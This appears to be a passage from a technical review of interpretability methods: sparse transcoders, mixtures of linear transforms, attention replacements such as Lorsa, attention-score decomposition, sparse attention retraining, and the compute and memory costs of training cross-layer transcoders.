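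A slope describes only small changes, so an input feature could have a large effect even where the slope is zero. To check, the group varied one input feature at a time, holding the others fixed, and plotted how one output feature responded. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a jump and then straight, and 2% had other shapes. In Pythia 410M, where the median input activation was 2.5, lowering an input feature by 1 changed the output feature by almost exactly the amount predicted from the slope in 97.7% of cases.

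This makes the slopes reliable on a single token, but they still vary from token to token. In layer 15 of Pythia 410M, across the tokens where both features in a pair fired, the slope's average size had a median of 0.00068 over pairs, and its standard deviation had a median of 0.00026. Half of the pairs fired together on six tokens or fewer, so these figures are rough, but the median standard deviation is more than a third of the median average size. In a plain transcoder, the connection between two features is the same on every token, but the transcoder has to imitate the MLP, while Farnik and colleagues analyse the MLP itself. They considered the two methods too different for a meaningful numerical comparison. Their version covers one layer at a time and does not yet handle the gated MLPs of most recent models.

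### Connections that are either on or off

An informal post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, extends the idea to a whole network and makes the connections independent of the input. Its author trained cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs, along with a learned mask $M$ that keeps or deletes each connection $V$:

$$a_{\text{later}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\, a_{\text{earlier}}\Big)$$

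Each pair of features is either always connected or never connected, so researchers don't have to choose a cutoff, and the deleted connections can't cause interference. Training also includes an ordinary pass on the original model's activations. Without this pass, the masked model might learn to reconstruct the activations by a completely different mechanism.

The author tested this on Pythia 70M. In the version he examined most closely, the typical feature kept about 100 connections. Many features and connections made sense, but many features never fired, and reconstruction was poor even with no connections deleted, partly because errors accumulated from layer to layer. He drew few conclusions about the approach from these results. The mask needs one entry for every pair of features, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of features.

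Splitting concepts too finely, as large CLTs do, also adds connections. A later feature that should depend on animals in general might have to connect to hundreds of features for particular animals, and a mask cannot merge those features.

### What a single threshold cannot express

A transcoder feature makes one linear test of its input and, if the input passes, writes one fixed direction. Addition shows how this multiplies features. Suppose a model represents the digits 0 to 9 as points on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and adds 3 by rotating the circle by 108 degrees. The digit 2, at 72 degrees, moves to 180 degrees, which is the position of 5:

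$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.31 & -0.95 \\ 0.95 & -0.31 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.31 \\ 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a model represents the ten digits as points on a circle, it can add a fixed number by rotating the circle. A transcoder with one active feature per token needs ten features to reproduce this rotation, one for each starting digit. To add any digit to any other, it needs 100 features, one for each pair of digits, whereas ten rotations are enough, one for each number added. A transcoder could also reproduce the rotation, like any linear map, with two features per dimension, but none of these features would represent a digit. A skip transcoder's linear map can rotate the circle, but it would apply the same rotation on every token, whichever number the model has to add.

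Products are also difficult. A unit in a gated MLP can output roughly $x_1 x_2$ when both are large and positive. While a transcoder feature is active, its output changes at a fixed rate with $x_1$, but the product changes at the rate $x_2$. Along the line $x_1 = x_2 = t$, the product is $t^2$, and a transcoder could approximate it between 0 and 4 with four features:

$$\text{ReLU}(t) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-3)$$

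This is exact at whole numbers and close in between, giving 12.5 instead of 12.25 at $t = 3.5$. But if the features read the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the sum gives 4 for the inputs 3 and 1, whose product is 3. Correcting such errors takes more features.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

The "lookup table" features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition, such as one for 6 + 9, may be a case of this problem. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary Anthropic note from 2025, call the lookup table accurate in some sense but very inefficient, since other research suggests that transformers place numbers in a geometric structure where simple transformations do arithmetic. Their alternative, MOLT, replaces the MLP with

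$$\text{MOLT}(x) = \sum_m \phi(g_m \cdot x - b_m)\; U_m V_m\, x$$

Each unit, called a transform, has a gate $\phi(g_m \cdot x - b_m)$ that works like a transcoder feature's activation. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_m V_m$, whereas a transcoder feature writes a fixed direction. One transform can rotate the circle of digits when the text requires adding 3. Another, whose gate reads $x_1$ and whose matrix reads $x_2$, can output their product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

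The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's activation by the size of its matrix, as other sparse models multiply by the length of the decoder vector. Full matrices would take too many parameters, so each one is the product of a tall matrix $U_m$ and a wide matrix $V_m$, which limits its rank (the number of independent directions it can act on). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best mixture the group found had $N$ transforms of rank 512, $2N$ of rank 256, and so on down to $16N$ of rank 32, so the transforms of each rank together have about the same number of parameters.

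The group compared MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on Haiku's middle layer. At the same L0, the MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error. Even the smallest MOLTs were better at every sparsity level than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features and seemed to stop improving at that scale, though the researchers say poor tuning may be the reason.

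They also measured how similarly each replacement and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input, using the cosine similarity of their flattened Jacobians in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders at the same L0. Similarity fell as transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs.

Part of this gap follows from the rank of the Jacobians. A transcoder with 32 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 32. If a layer responded equally strongly in all 768 directions of its stream, the best possible cosine similarity would be $\sqrt{32/768}$, about 0.2. The limit is higher for real layers, which respond more strongly in some directions than others. A MOLT with 32 active transforms can have a Jacobian of far higher rank. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin, 2026) reports a problem besides rank. Transcoder features that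 don't closely resemble one of the MLP's neurons fail to match the MLP's Jacobian.

### Reading a transform

The gates were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Some, mostly in early layers, fired on particular words, and others fired on more abstract contexts. High-rank transforms were active more often but were still interpretable. For example, one fired on periods and another on Spanish text.

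It is harder to say what a transform does once it is active. A transform has no direction of its own to read or write, so Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the stream before and after the layer. For a feature before the layer that writes $d_s$ and one after it that reads $e_t$, the connection through the layer is

$$\sum_m \phi(g_m \cdot x - b_m)\; e_t^\top U_m V_m\, d_s$$

The product of the matrices is a fixed number for each transform, but the gate that multiplies it depends on the input. The total connection therefore changes with the input, unlike in plain transcoders. Ranking pairs by the fixed number did not give readable results, presumably because of the same interference that affects transcoder weights.

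Attribution graphs worked better. The researchers labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it, much as a graph can show which attention heads carried information between tokens. Some transforms performed understandable operations. But many connections went through transforms that fire on words like "is" or "Assistant", and in one case a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which added no information. The researchers found these graphs more unwieldy than transcoder graphs and did not claim that MOLTs are strictly better.

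### Mixture of Decoders

At about the same time, a group led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed a similar layer with full-rank maps, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. It has as many hidden units $z$ as the original MLP, and these are not sparse. Sparsity applies to the matrices that turn the hidden units into an output, called experts:

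$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n\, W_n^\top z, \qquad a = \text{TopK}(G^\top x), \qquad z = \sigma(E^\top x)$$

With a separate matrix for each of the 86,000 experts used for one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the layer would need 2.16 trillion parameters. The group instead gave all experts a shared matrix $D$ and each expert its own list $c_n$, with one number per output dimension:

$$W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n), \qquad \text{MxD}(x) = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top z)$$

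where the rows of $C$ are the lists $c_n$. Suppose the shared part $D^\top z$ is $(2, -1, 4)$, and two experts are active, one with $a = 1$ and the list $(1, 1, 1)$, the other with $a = 0.5$ and the list $(1, 2, -1)$. The combined scaling is $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$, so the output is $(3, -2, 2)$.

Each expert has the same rank as $D$ if its $c_n$ contains no zeros, because $\text{diag}(c_n)$ is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix leaves rank unchanged. The rank of $D$ can match that of the MLP's own output matrix. In the trained layers, the experts' average rank was 99% of the maximum. By contrast, a transcoder's output with $K$ active features always lies in the $K$-dimensional space those features span (apart from the constant vector).

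Although the experts have full rank, they can only rescale the output dimensions of a shared map, so they are not independent of each other. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms take on narrower, more interpretable roles, but have not compared the two designs. The Wisconsin group tested low-rank experts of another design, which reconstructed the layer worse as the rank fell, but still better than transcoders.

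The group trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B, with nearly equal numbers of parameters. For Llama, $z$ was a gated hidden layer like the model's own. MxDs gave a lower language-model loss at every sparsity level, and with the fewest active units their normalized error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. When the models continued 512 prompts, text generated with MxDs also stayed identical to the original model's for longer than text generated with transcoders. On 24 classification tasks, single experts were about as good as transcoder features at recognising topics, languages and similar properties. Amplifying single experts or features during text generation also gave comparable results, as judged by two language models.

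These results don't show that MxDs are equally interpretable overall. The classification tasks test when an expert is active, but not what it computes. That computation depends on thousands of dense hidden units, which may be as hard to understand as the neurons of the original MLP. The group also found that one expert tended to be active on all inputs and apply a common base transformation, as the linear map does in a skip transcoder. They could train MxDs without this expert with a small loss in performance.

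### Sparse linear neurons from the start

MOLTs and MxDs imitate a layer after training. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, instead trained language models with sparse linear units in place of every MLP. In this layer, called sgatlin, a gating network chooses a few neurons from a large pool and gives each a weight $g_i$:

$$\text{sgatlin}(x) = \sum_{i:\, g_i \neq 0} g_i\; w^{\text{out}}_i \left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x\right)$$

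Each neuron is a rank-one linear map. The layer adds up several parallel channels with eight active neurons each. To choose among a million neurons, the gating network computes two lists of 1,000 scores and searches their combinations, so the pool can grow without a proportional increase in computation. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active on a token.

The neurons have no activation function, and adding one made the models worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Across four training budgets, sgatlin did as well as or better than standard, gated and mixture-of-experts layers at equal compute. That comparison counts arithmetic operations, and current hardware runs dense layers more efficiently, so sgatlin may compare less well on training time.

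Once the gating weights are fixed, the layer is exactly linear. Freezing the attention patterns and normalization as well makes everything before the final softmax one linear map plus a constant. The result is much like a local replacement model, but with no transcoder errors to add back because nothing has been replaced.

Schug tried to interpret these layers in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. He treated the gating weights on a token as a label for the circuit, rather than describing individual neurons, and searched other stories for tokens with similar weights. The nearest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. The word "wore" had no close matches. He then gave the model prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about another noun. This moved the prediction only moderately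 towards the other noun's adjective. The study shows that similar circuits serve similar words, but not what any one circuit computes. It also covers only a small model, and the method cannot be applied to existing models without retraining them.

### The price of richer units

The amount of information needed to describe a unit depends on what the unit does when active. The table compares how many parameters belong to each unit alone in a 768-dimensional stream, excluding thresholds and gating networks with shared weights.

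| Unit | What it adds when active | Numbers of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | A fixed direction, scaled by one reading | 1,536 |
| sgatlin neuron | A fixed direction, scaled by a reading times a gate | 1,536 |
| MxD expert | A rescaled copy of a dense shared output | 1,536 |
| MOLT transform, rank 32 | A linear map of the input | about 50,000 |
| MOLT transform, rank 512 | A linear map of the input | about 787,000 |

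Comparisons at equal L0 favour MOLTs and MxDs because one active transform can do as much computation as hundreds of features. Both also fit better with equal numbers of parameters, so their accuracy advantage is real. But nobody has yet scored descriptions of what transforms or experts do as systematically as descriptions of when features fire. A rotation that adds 3 is simpler to describe than ten separate lookup features, but only if someone recognises it as a rotation. To describe an arbitrary matrix of rank 512, a researcher would have to trace many pairs of features through it, and the resulting description might be no shorter than a list of transcoder features.

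## Replacing attention layers (2025–2026)

Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms all replace MLP layers and leave the attention layers as they are. The circuit-tracing pipeline that Ge and colleagues built in 2024 and the local replacement models of 2025 make the MLPs and the OV part of attention linear, but they don't account for the QK part. Graphs with fixed attention patterns therefore can't explain why the model attended to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" example. They also don't show which head moved the information, because each connection adds up all the heads and chains of heads between two features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that this makes the graph useless for many prompts.

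### Attention superposition

The obvious remedy is to interpret the heads one by one, but this works only for some of them. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 Small and could not interpret more than 90% of them. Other heads have several unrelated functions, such as successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also copy tokens and help with acronyms.

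The suspected cause is attention superposition, in which a layer performs many more simple operations than it has heads, with each operation spread over several heads and each head performing parts of several operations. A 2024 toy model from Anthropic had five such operations in two heads. If this hypothesis is right, a single head's attention pattern can be misleading because it mixes the patterns of unrelated operations.

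### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

In April 2025, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, proposed a replacement for the whole attention layer, called Lorsa. It is similar to a transcoder, except that its units read from several tokens. Each unit is an attention head that reads one direction $w_V^h$ and writes one direction $w_O^h$:

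$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,\left(w_V^h \cdot x_j\right), \qquad \text{Lorsa}(x)_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

Here $A^h$ is the head's own attention pattern, which it computes from queries and keys like an ordinary head, and $z_i^h$ is its activation at token $i$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output at each token. The training loss is the squared error between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

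Because the activation is a sum over earlier tokens, a researcher can see how much each token contributed. If a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reads values of 5, 1 and 0 from them, its activation is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.7, nearly all from the first token. He et al. call this breakdown the z pattern.

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in an original layer | 12 | 32 |
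| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each Lorsa head would also look for just one direction in the query and one in the key. But performance dropped significantly when He and colleagues reduced the QK dimension, so they kept it at the original size and made 64 or 128 heads share each set of QK weights. Each group of heads that shares weights is almost an ordinary attention head whose output dimensions have to be sparse. The heads in a group often have related but distinct functions, and some groups have no clear common theme. The researchers consider this sharing a significant limitation because they cannot be sure that heads that share QK weights can be understood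 independently.

### The heads that Lorsa finds

Lorsa recovered several kinds of head that researchers had earlier found by hand, including induction heads, successor heads and heads that attend to the first token regardless of content. Its versions are more specific. For example, one Lorsa head for Pythia 160M performs induction only for the word "you", and it corresponds about equally to two of the original model's heads in the same layer. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads were spread over several original heads in this way, which supports the superposition hypothesis.

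In Llama 3.1 8B, the group found heads that fetch numbers for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads bring the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Other heads attend from all the later tokens in a sentence to words on one theme, such as the presidency. The peer-reviewed version of the paper (He et al., 2026) also describes induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

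The group also compared Lorsa heads with features from equally large SAEs trained on attention outputs, using a language model to describe and score 100 of each per layer. In 24 comparisons on Pythia 160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. The results are good evidence of rough parity but little evidence that either is better. Both scored lower in deeper layers.

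Most Lorsa heads never fired, which wasted much of the computation. This seems to be partly because attention outputs occupy only some of the residual stream's dimensions, while the heads are initialized in random directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that initializing each group of Lorsa heads from one original head, using its QK weights and the subspaces it reads and writes, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction. This initialization may also favour solutions that resemble the original heads, which is a drawback when looking for operations spread over several heads.

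Lorsa computes its own attention patterns, which can differ from the model's because the loss compares only the outputs. For example, if "Sally" appears twice in a text, a Lorsa head could copy the name from one place while the model copies it from the other. Lorsa's QK weights explain why Lorsa attends to a token, but a separate test is needed to check whether the model attends to it for the same reason.

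### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Anthropic researchers had tried a similar but more ambitious design. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 note by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a wide attention layer trained to reproduce an original layer's output, with a penalty on the rank of each head's QK and OV matrices. In theory, the penalty they found should put independent patterns such as "keep … in mind" into separate heads but keep an induction operation together in one head of higher rank. Lorsa has to split induction across heads because each head writes a single direction, so it has one induction head for "you" and others for other words.

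Some heads in Anthropic's replacement layer were interpretable, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer had many settings to tune, the group had no clear measure for choosing among them, and they had trouble scaling the layer to large numbers of heads. They concluded that the approach could probably work but not easily, and turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem.

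One of these, the multi-token transcoder, computes features at each token, moves their activations with a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes the result at the destination. The group trained it with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. When each feature could use only one original head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features looked worse. This is further evidence of attention superposition.

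They also trained SAEs on the information that heads carry in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error, so attention operations seem to be shared across layers too. Single-layer replacements like Lorsa can't capture this sharing.

A multi-token transcoder uses the original attention patterns, so it can't explain how they form. To explain this, the group tried to reconstruct a head's pattern from pairs of features, each made up of one query feature and one key feature that interact only with each other. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the group added, and the reconstructed patterns were not accurate enough at a useful level of sparsity. The group suspected that pairs of single directions may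 not be able to describe how attention patterns form.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The method that Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025 doesn't replace attention. It keeps the original heads and asks which features produced each attention score. Before the softmax, the score between a query token $i$ and a key token $j$ multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If SAEs describe the stream at both tokens as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

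$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} a_m\, a_n \left(d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n\right) + \dots$$

Here $a_m$ and $d_m$ are the activation and decoder direction of a feature at the query token, and $a_n$ and $d_n$ are those of a feature at the key token. The omitted terms involve the SAEs' constant vectors and reconstruction errors, and including them makes the sum exact. The bracketed expression depends only on weights.

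Take a prompt that mentions visits to Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after the words "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Suppose a head at the last "Mary" looks back at "Sue", with these invented numbers:

| Feature at the last "Mary" (activation) | Feature at "Sue" (activation) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
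| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4.8, and most of it comes from matching "Mary" with the token that followed an earlier "Mary". In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found the same two strong interactions with weak cross terms, so at least two independent searches lead the model to "Sue".

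The softmax then makes each token's share of the attention depend on the other tokens' scores. If the first "Mary" has only the aunt-or-uncle feature, with activation 2, its score is 1.8, and "Sue" gets 95% of the attention between the two. If the first "Mary" had a score of 7.8 instead, "Sue" would get 5%, even though the contributions to its own score had not changed. The method decomposes the scores, but researchers still have to find the important competing tokens by hand.

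The group calculated how much each attention head contributes to each connection in the graph. This is impractical between distant transcoder features, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore built the graphs from residual stream SAEs at every layer, so that each connection passes through at most one attention layer. However, with SAEs in place of transcoders, the connections through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The group had also tried multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, but the errors from these replacements built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

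### What the attention scores revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the group removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from the QK computation of only the 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When the group kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, presumably because later heads otherwise compensate.

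On the question about the end of World War II, the responsible heads favoured tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The Anthropic researchers had suspected such a mechanism but could not test it with their earlier attribution graphs. The method did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

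For the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?", the group expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. The difference between a "Yes" for yellow and a "No" for red came from which attention heads moved features from "banana" to the colour word, not from which features they moved. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another attends when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns misses this mechanism because the answer depends on which heads attend.

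### Complete Replacement Models

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders in Complete Replacement Models, where sparse units replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of sparse models, builds attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, with Lorsa heads and transcoder features as separate kinds of node. For each Lorsa head, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both individually and in pairs, so the graph includes an explanation of where the head attends.

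The set has about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, 64 of which are active on a token. One head in layer 27 is labeled 'say "replace"' and raises the scores of "replace", "replacement", "substitution" and the Chinese word for "replace". Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced the tool in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, with an example graph but no figures for how closely the complete model reproduces Qwen's outputs. Such figures matter more here than for transcoders alone, because the errors from the two kinds of replacement can add up.

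### A chess network

Chess is a good test for these methods because researchers can check a feature's meaning against the rules of the game. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and Lorsa layers on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its input is a board position, with one token for each of the 64 squares.

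Three chess players rated how consistently each unit fired on one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa heads 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05. The raters did not see the Lorsa heads' z patterns, which would probably have made the heads easier to interpret. For selected units, the researchers also wrote rules and measured precision (how often the rule holds when the unit fires) and recall (how often the unit fires when the rule holds).

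| Apparent meaning | Unit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | Lorsa, layer 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | Transcoder, layer 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the predicted move | Transcoder, layer 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Checkmate threat from the opponent's queen | Transcoder, layer 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The group attributes low recall to features that split a concept more finely than the rule does. The table covers units the group chose for being interpretable, so it doesn't show how well rules fit a typical unit.

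To trace a move, Lin and colleagues removed features' contributions from the network's residual stream one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. They then measured how removing each important feature changed the later ones. The original network computes these effects, so errors in the replacement layers don't accumulate. But an effect measured this way includes every route between two features, so it doesn't show whether they are directly connected.

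In the position studied, White could checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. In the pathways, several attention layers passed on the information that a bishop on d3 controls h7, and the network also took account of a rook defending along its row. The group traced the low probability to features that give too much weight to defensive duties connected with the pawn on g2. It presents this as a possible explanation for the network's blind spots, based on a detailed study of a single position.

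### Making the model's own attention sparse

All these methods try to explain attention as the model learned it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study first released in December 2025, instead retrained the model so that its attention would be simpler. Softmax weights can be tiny but never zero, so every token normally passes something to every later one. The group therefore multiplied each attention weight by a gate $G_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

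$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the match between query and key into a probability that the gate is open. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss below a chosen limit. The pressure for sparsity increases when the loss is under the limit and eases when the loss rises above it.

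| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

On GPT-2's 64-token training texts, keeping 0.22% of connections leaves fewer than ten per head. Loss rose slightly because the group deliberately set its limits just above the original values. OLMo did about as well as before on a range of benchmarks. The group also looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. In the sparse models, these circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. With cross-layer transcoders, fewer heads also carried each connection between two features, which reduces the problem that Kamath and colleagues solved by using SAEs at every layer.

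The sparse model has no replacement error because it computes its own outputs. But further training has changed its weights, so a circuit in the sparse model may not exist in the original. Draye and colleagues found it helpful to add a loss term that keeps the two models' predictions close, but similar predictions do not show that the models compute them in the same way. If a developer deploys the sparse model, researchers can directly study the system people use. Otherwise, its circuits are only hypotheses about the original model, which researchers would have to test on that model.

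## Training costs and public releases (2024–2026)

Few researchers can retrain a large model as Draye's group did, so most circuit tracing is possible only if someone has trained a replacement for the model being studied. Replacements are often larger than the original models, which has limited how many models have one.

### How many weights each replacement needs

Take a model with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$ and $N$ features per layer. Each feature of a per-layer transcoder needs $d$ weights for the direction it reads and $d$ for the direction it writes. A skip transcoder adds a $d \times d$ matrix in every layer. A CLT feature also needs $d$ weights for reading, but it has between $L$ decoder vectors (in layer 1) and one (in the last layer). The sum $L + (L-1) + \dots + 1$ is $L(L+1)/2$, so without thresholds and constant vectors the totals are

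$$W_{\text{per-layer}} = 2LNd, \qquad W_{\text{skip}} = 2LNd + Ld^2, \qquad W_{\text{CLT}} = LNd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,Nd$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. With 16,384 features per layer, $Nd$ is 37.7 million.

| Replacement | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Skip transcoders | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion, plus 0.14 billion for the linear maps | 2.1 billion |
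| CLT | 0.98 billion | 13.2 billion | 14.2 billion |

The CLT for Gemma 2 2B has more than five times as many weights as the model, and 93% of them are in its decoder vectors. For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT is $(L+3)/4$ times as large as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so the ratio grows with depth.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint project of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others, tried to shrink the decoder with an "incremental" CLT. It gives each layer a single decoder, which all the features from that layer and earlier ones use:

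$$\hat{y}^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

In one variant of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features with the same index write the same direction at a given layer. For example, feature 7 of layer 1 and feature 7 of layer 3 write the same direction at layer 3. This variant has as many weights as per-layer transcoders. On GPT-2 it did about as well as per-layer transcoders of similar size, and with an added skip connection it came close to an ordinary CLT of similar size.

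### Estimated and actual training compute

A straightforward implementation takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per training token, about two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two open models, assuming that Nvidia H100 GPUs run at half their peak speed.

| Model | Total features | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
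|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 |

The rule of six gives $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ for the smaller run, close to the published figure. The larger run needs 18 times as much compute. A factor of 7.5 comes from the additional features and tokens, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the larger model's width and depth.

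Actual runs can take much longer than these estimates. The open library *CLT-Forge* was released in March 2026, and its developers used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. By the formula above, this CLT has 20.4 billion weights. (The library's paper gives 27.4 billion, but for a CLT 1.5 times as wide, and it leaves out one set of decoders.) Training on 307 million tokens took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 H100-hours, compared with about 21 at the speed Ameisen's group assumed. The estimates are therefore better read as what a well-optimized system could achieve than as a budget for an academic group. The trained CLT left about a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

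Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train, though tuning adds to the total. Shabalin needed about 140 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, to train five sets covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B, or 28 hours per set. Training runs and searches for good settings on one layer of the same model had taken about 300 hours. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a transcoder for every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on 32 H200s. The researchers discarded the token that marks the start of each text because it made training unstable.

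### Skipping the inactive features

Most of the computation in a dense decoder is wasted, because inactive features contribute nothing. In the Gemma 2 2B example, if 100 features are active on a token, with an average of 13.5 decoder vectors each, the reconstruction depends on 3.1 million of the 13.2 billion decoder weights. The encoder still has to compute every feature's activation to find out which are active. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse decoding could reduce a CLT's compute by a factor of up to $L/2$, but they did not implement it.

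The gain in time is smaller because a dense multiplication loads each weight once and uses it for many tokens, whereas a sparse one has to fetch decoder vectors for each token separately. *CLT-Forge* therefore starts training with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once few enough features are active. The two were equally fast at about 20 active features with 8 features per stream dimension, 50 with 16 and 100 with 32. In the Llama run, the number of active features fell below 100 about a third of the way through.

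The speed of sparse decoding also depends on the GPU routine. Lindsey and colleagues timed five routines on the same task. The slowest took 8.35 seconds, the fastest took 0.84, and the one in *CLT-Forge* took 1.87. According to InfoQ (2026), Google designed its own sparse routines for Gemma Scope 2, its second release of sparse models, so that complexity would grow only linearly with the number of layers.

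### Splitting a CLT across GPUs

The 20.4 billion weights of the Llama CLT take up 41 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every weight. Lindsey and colleagues found that these averages generally needed 32-bit precision for stable training, though 8 bits worked in some cases. At 32 bits they would add 163 GB, about twice the 80 GB of memory on one H100.

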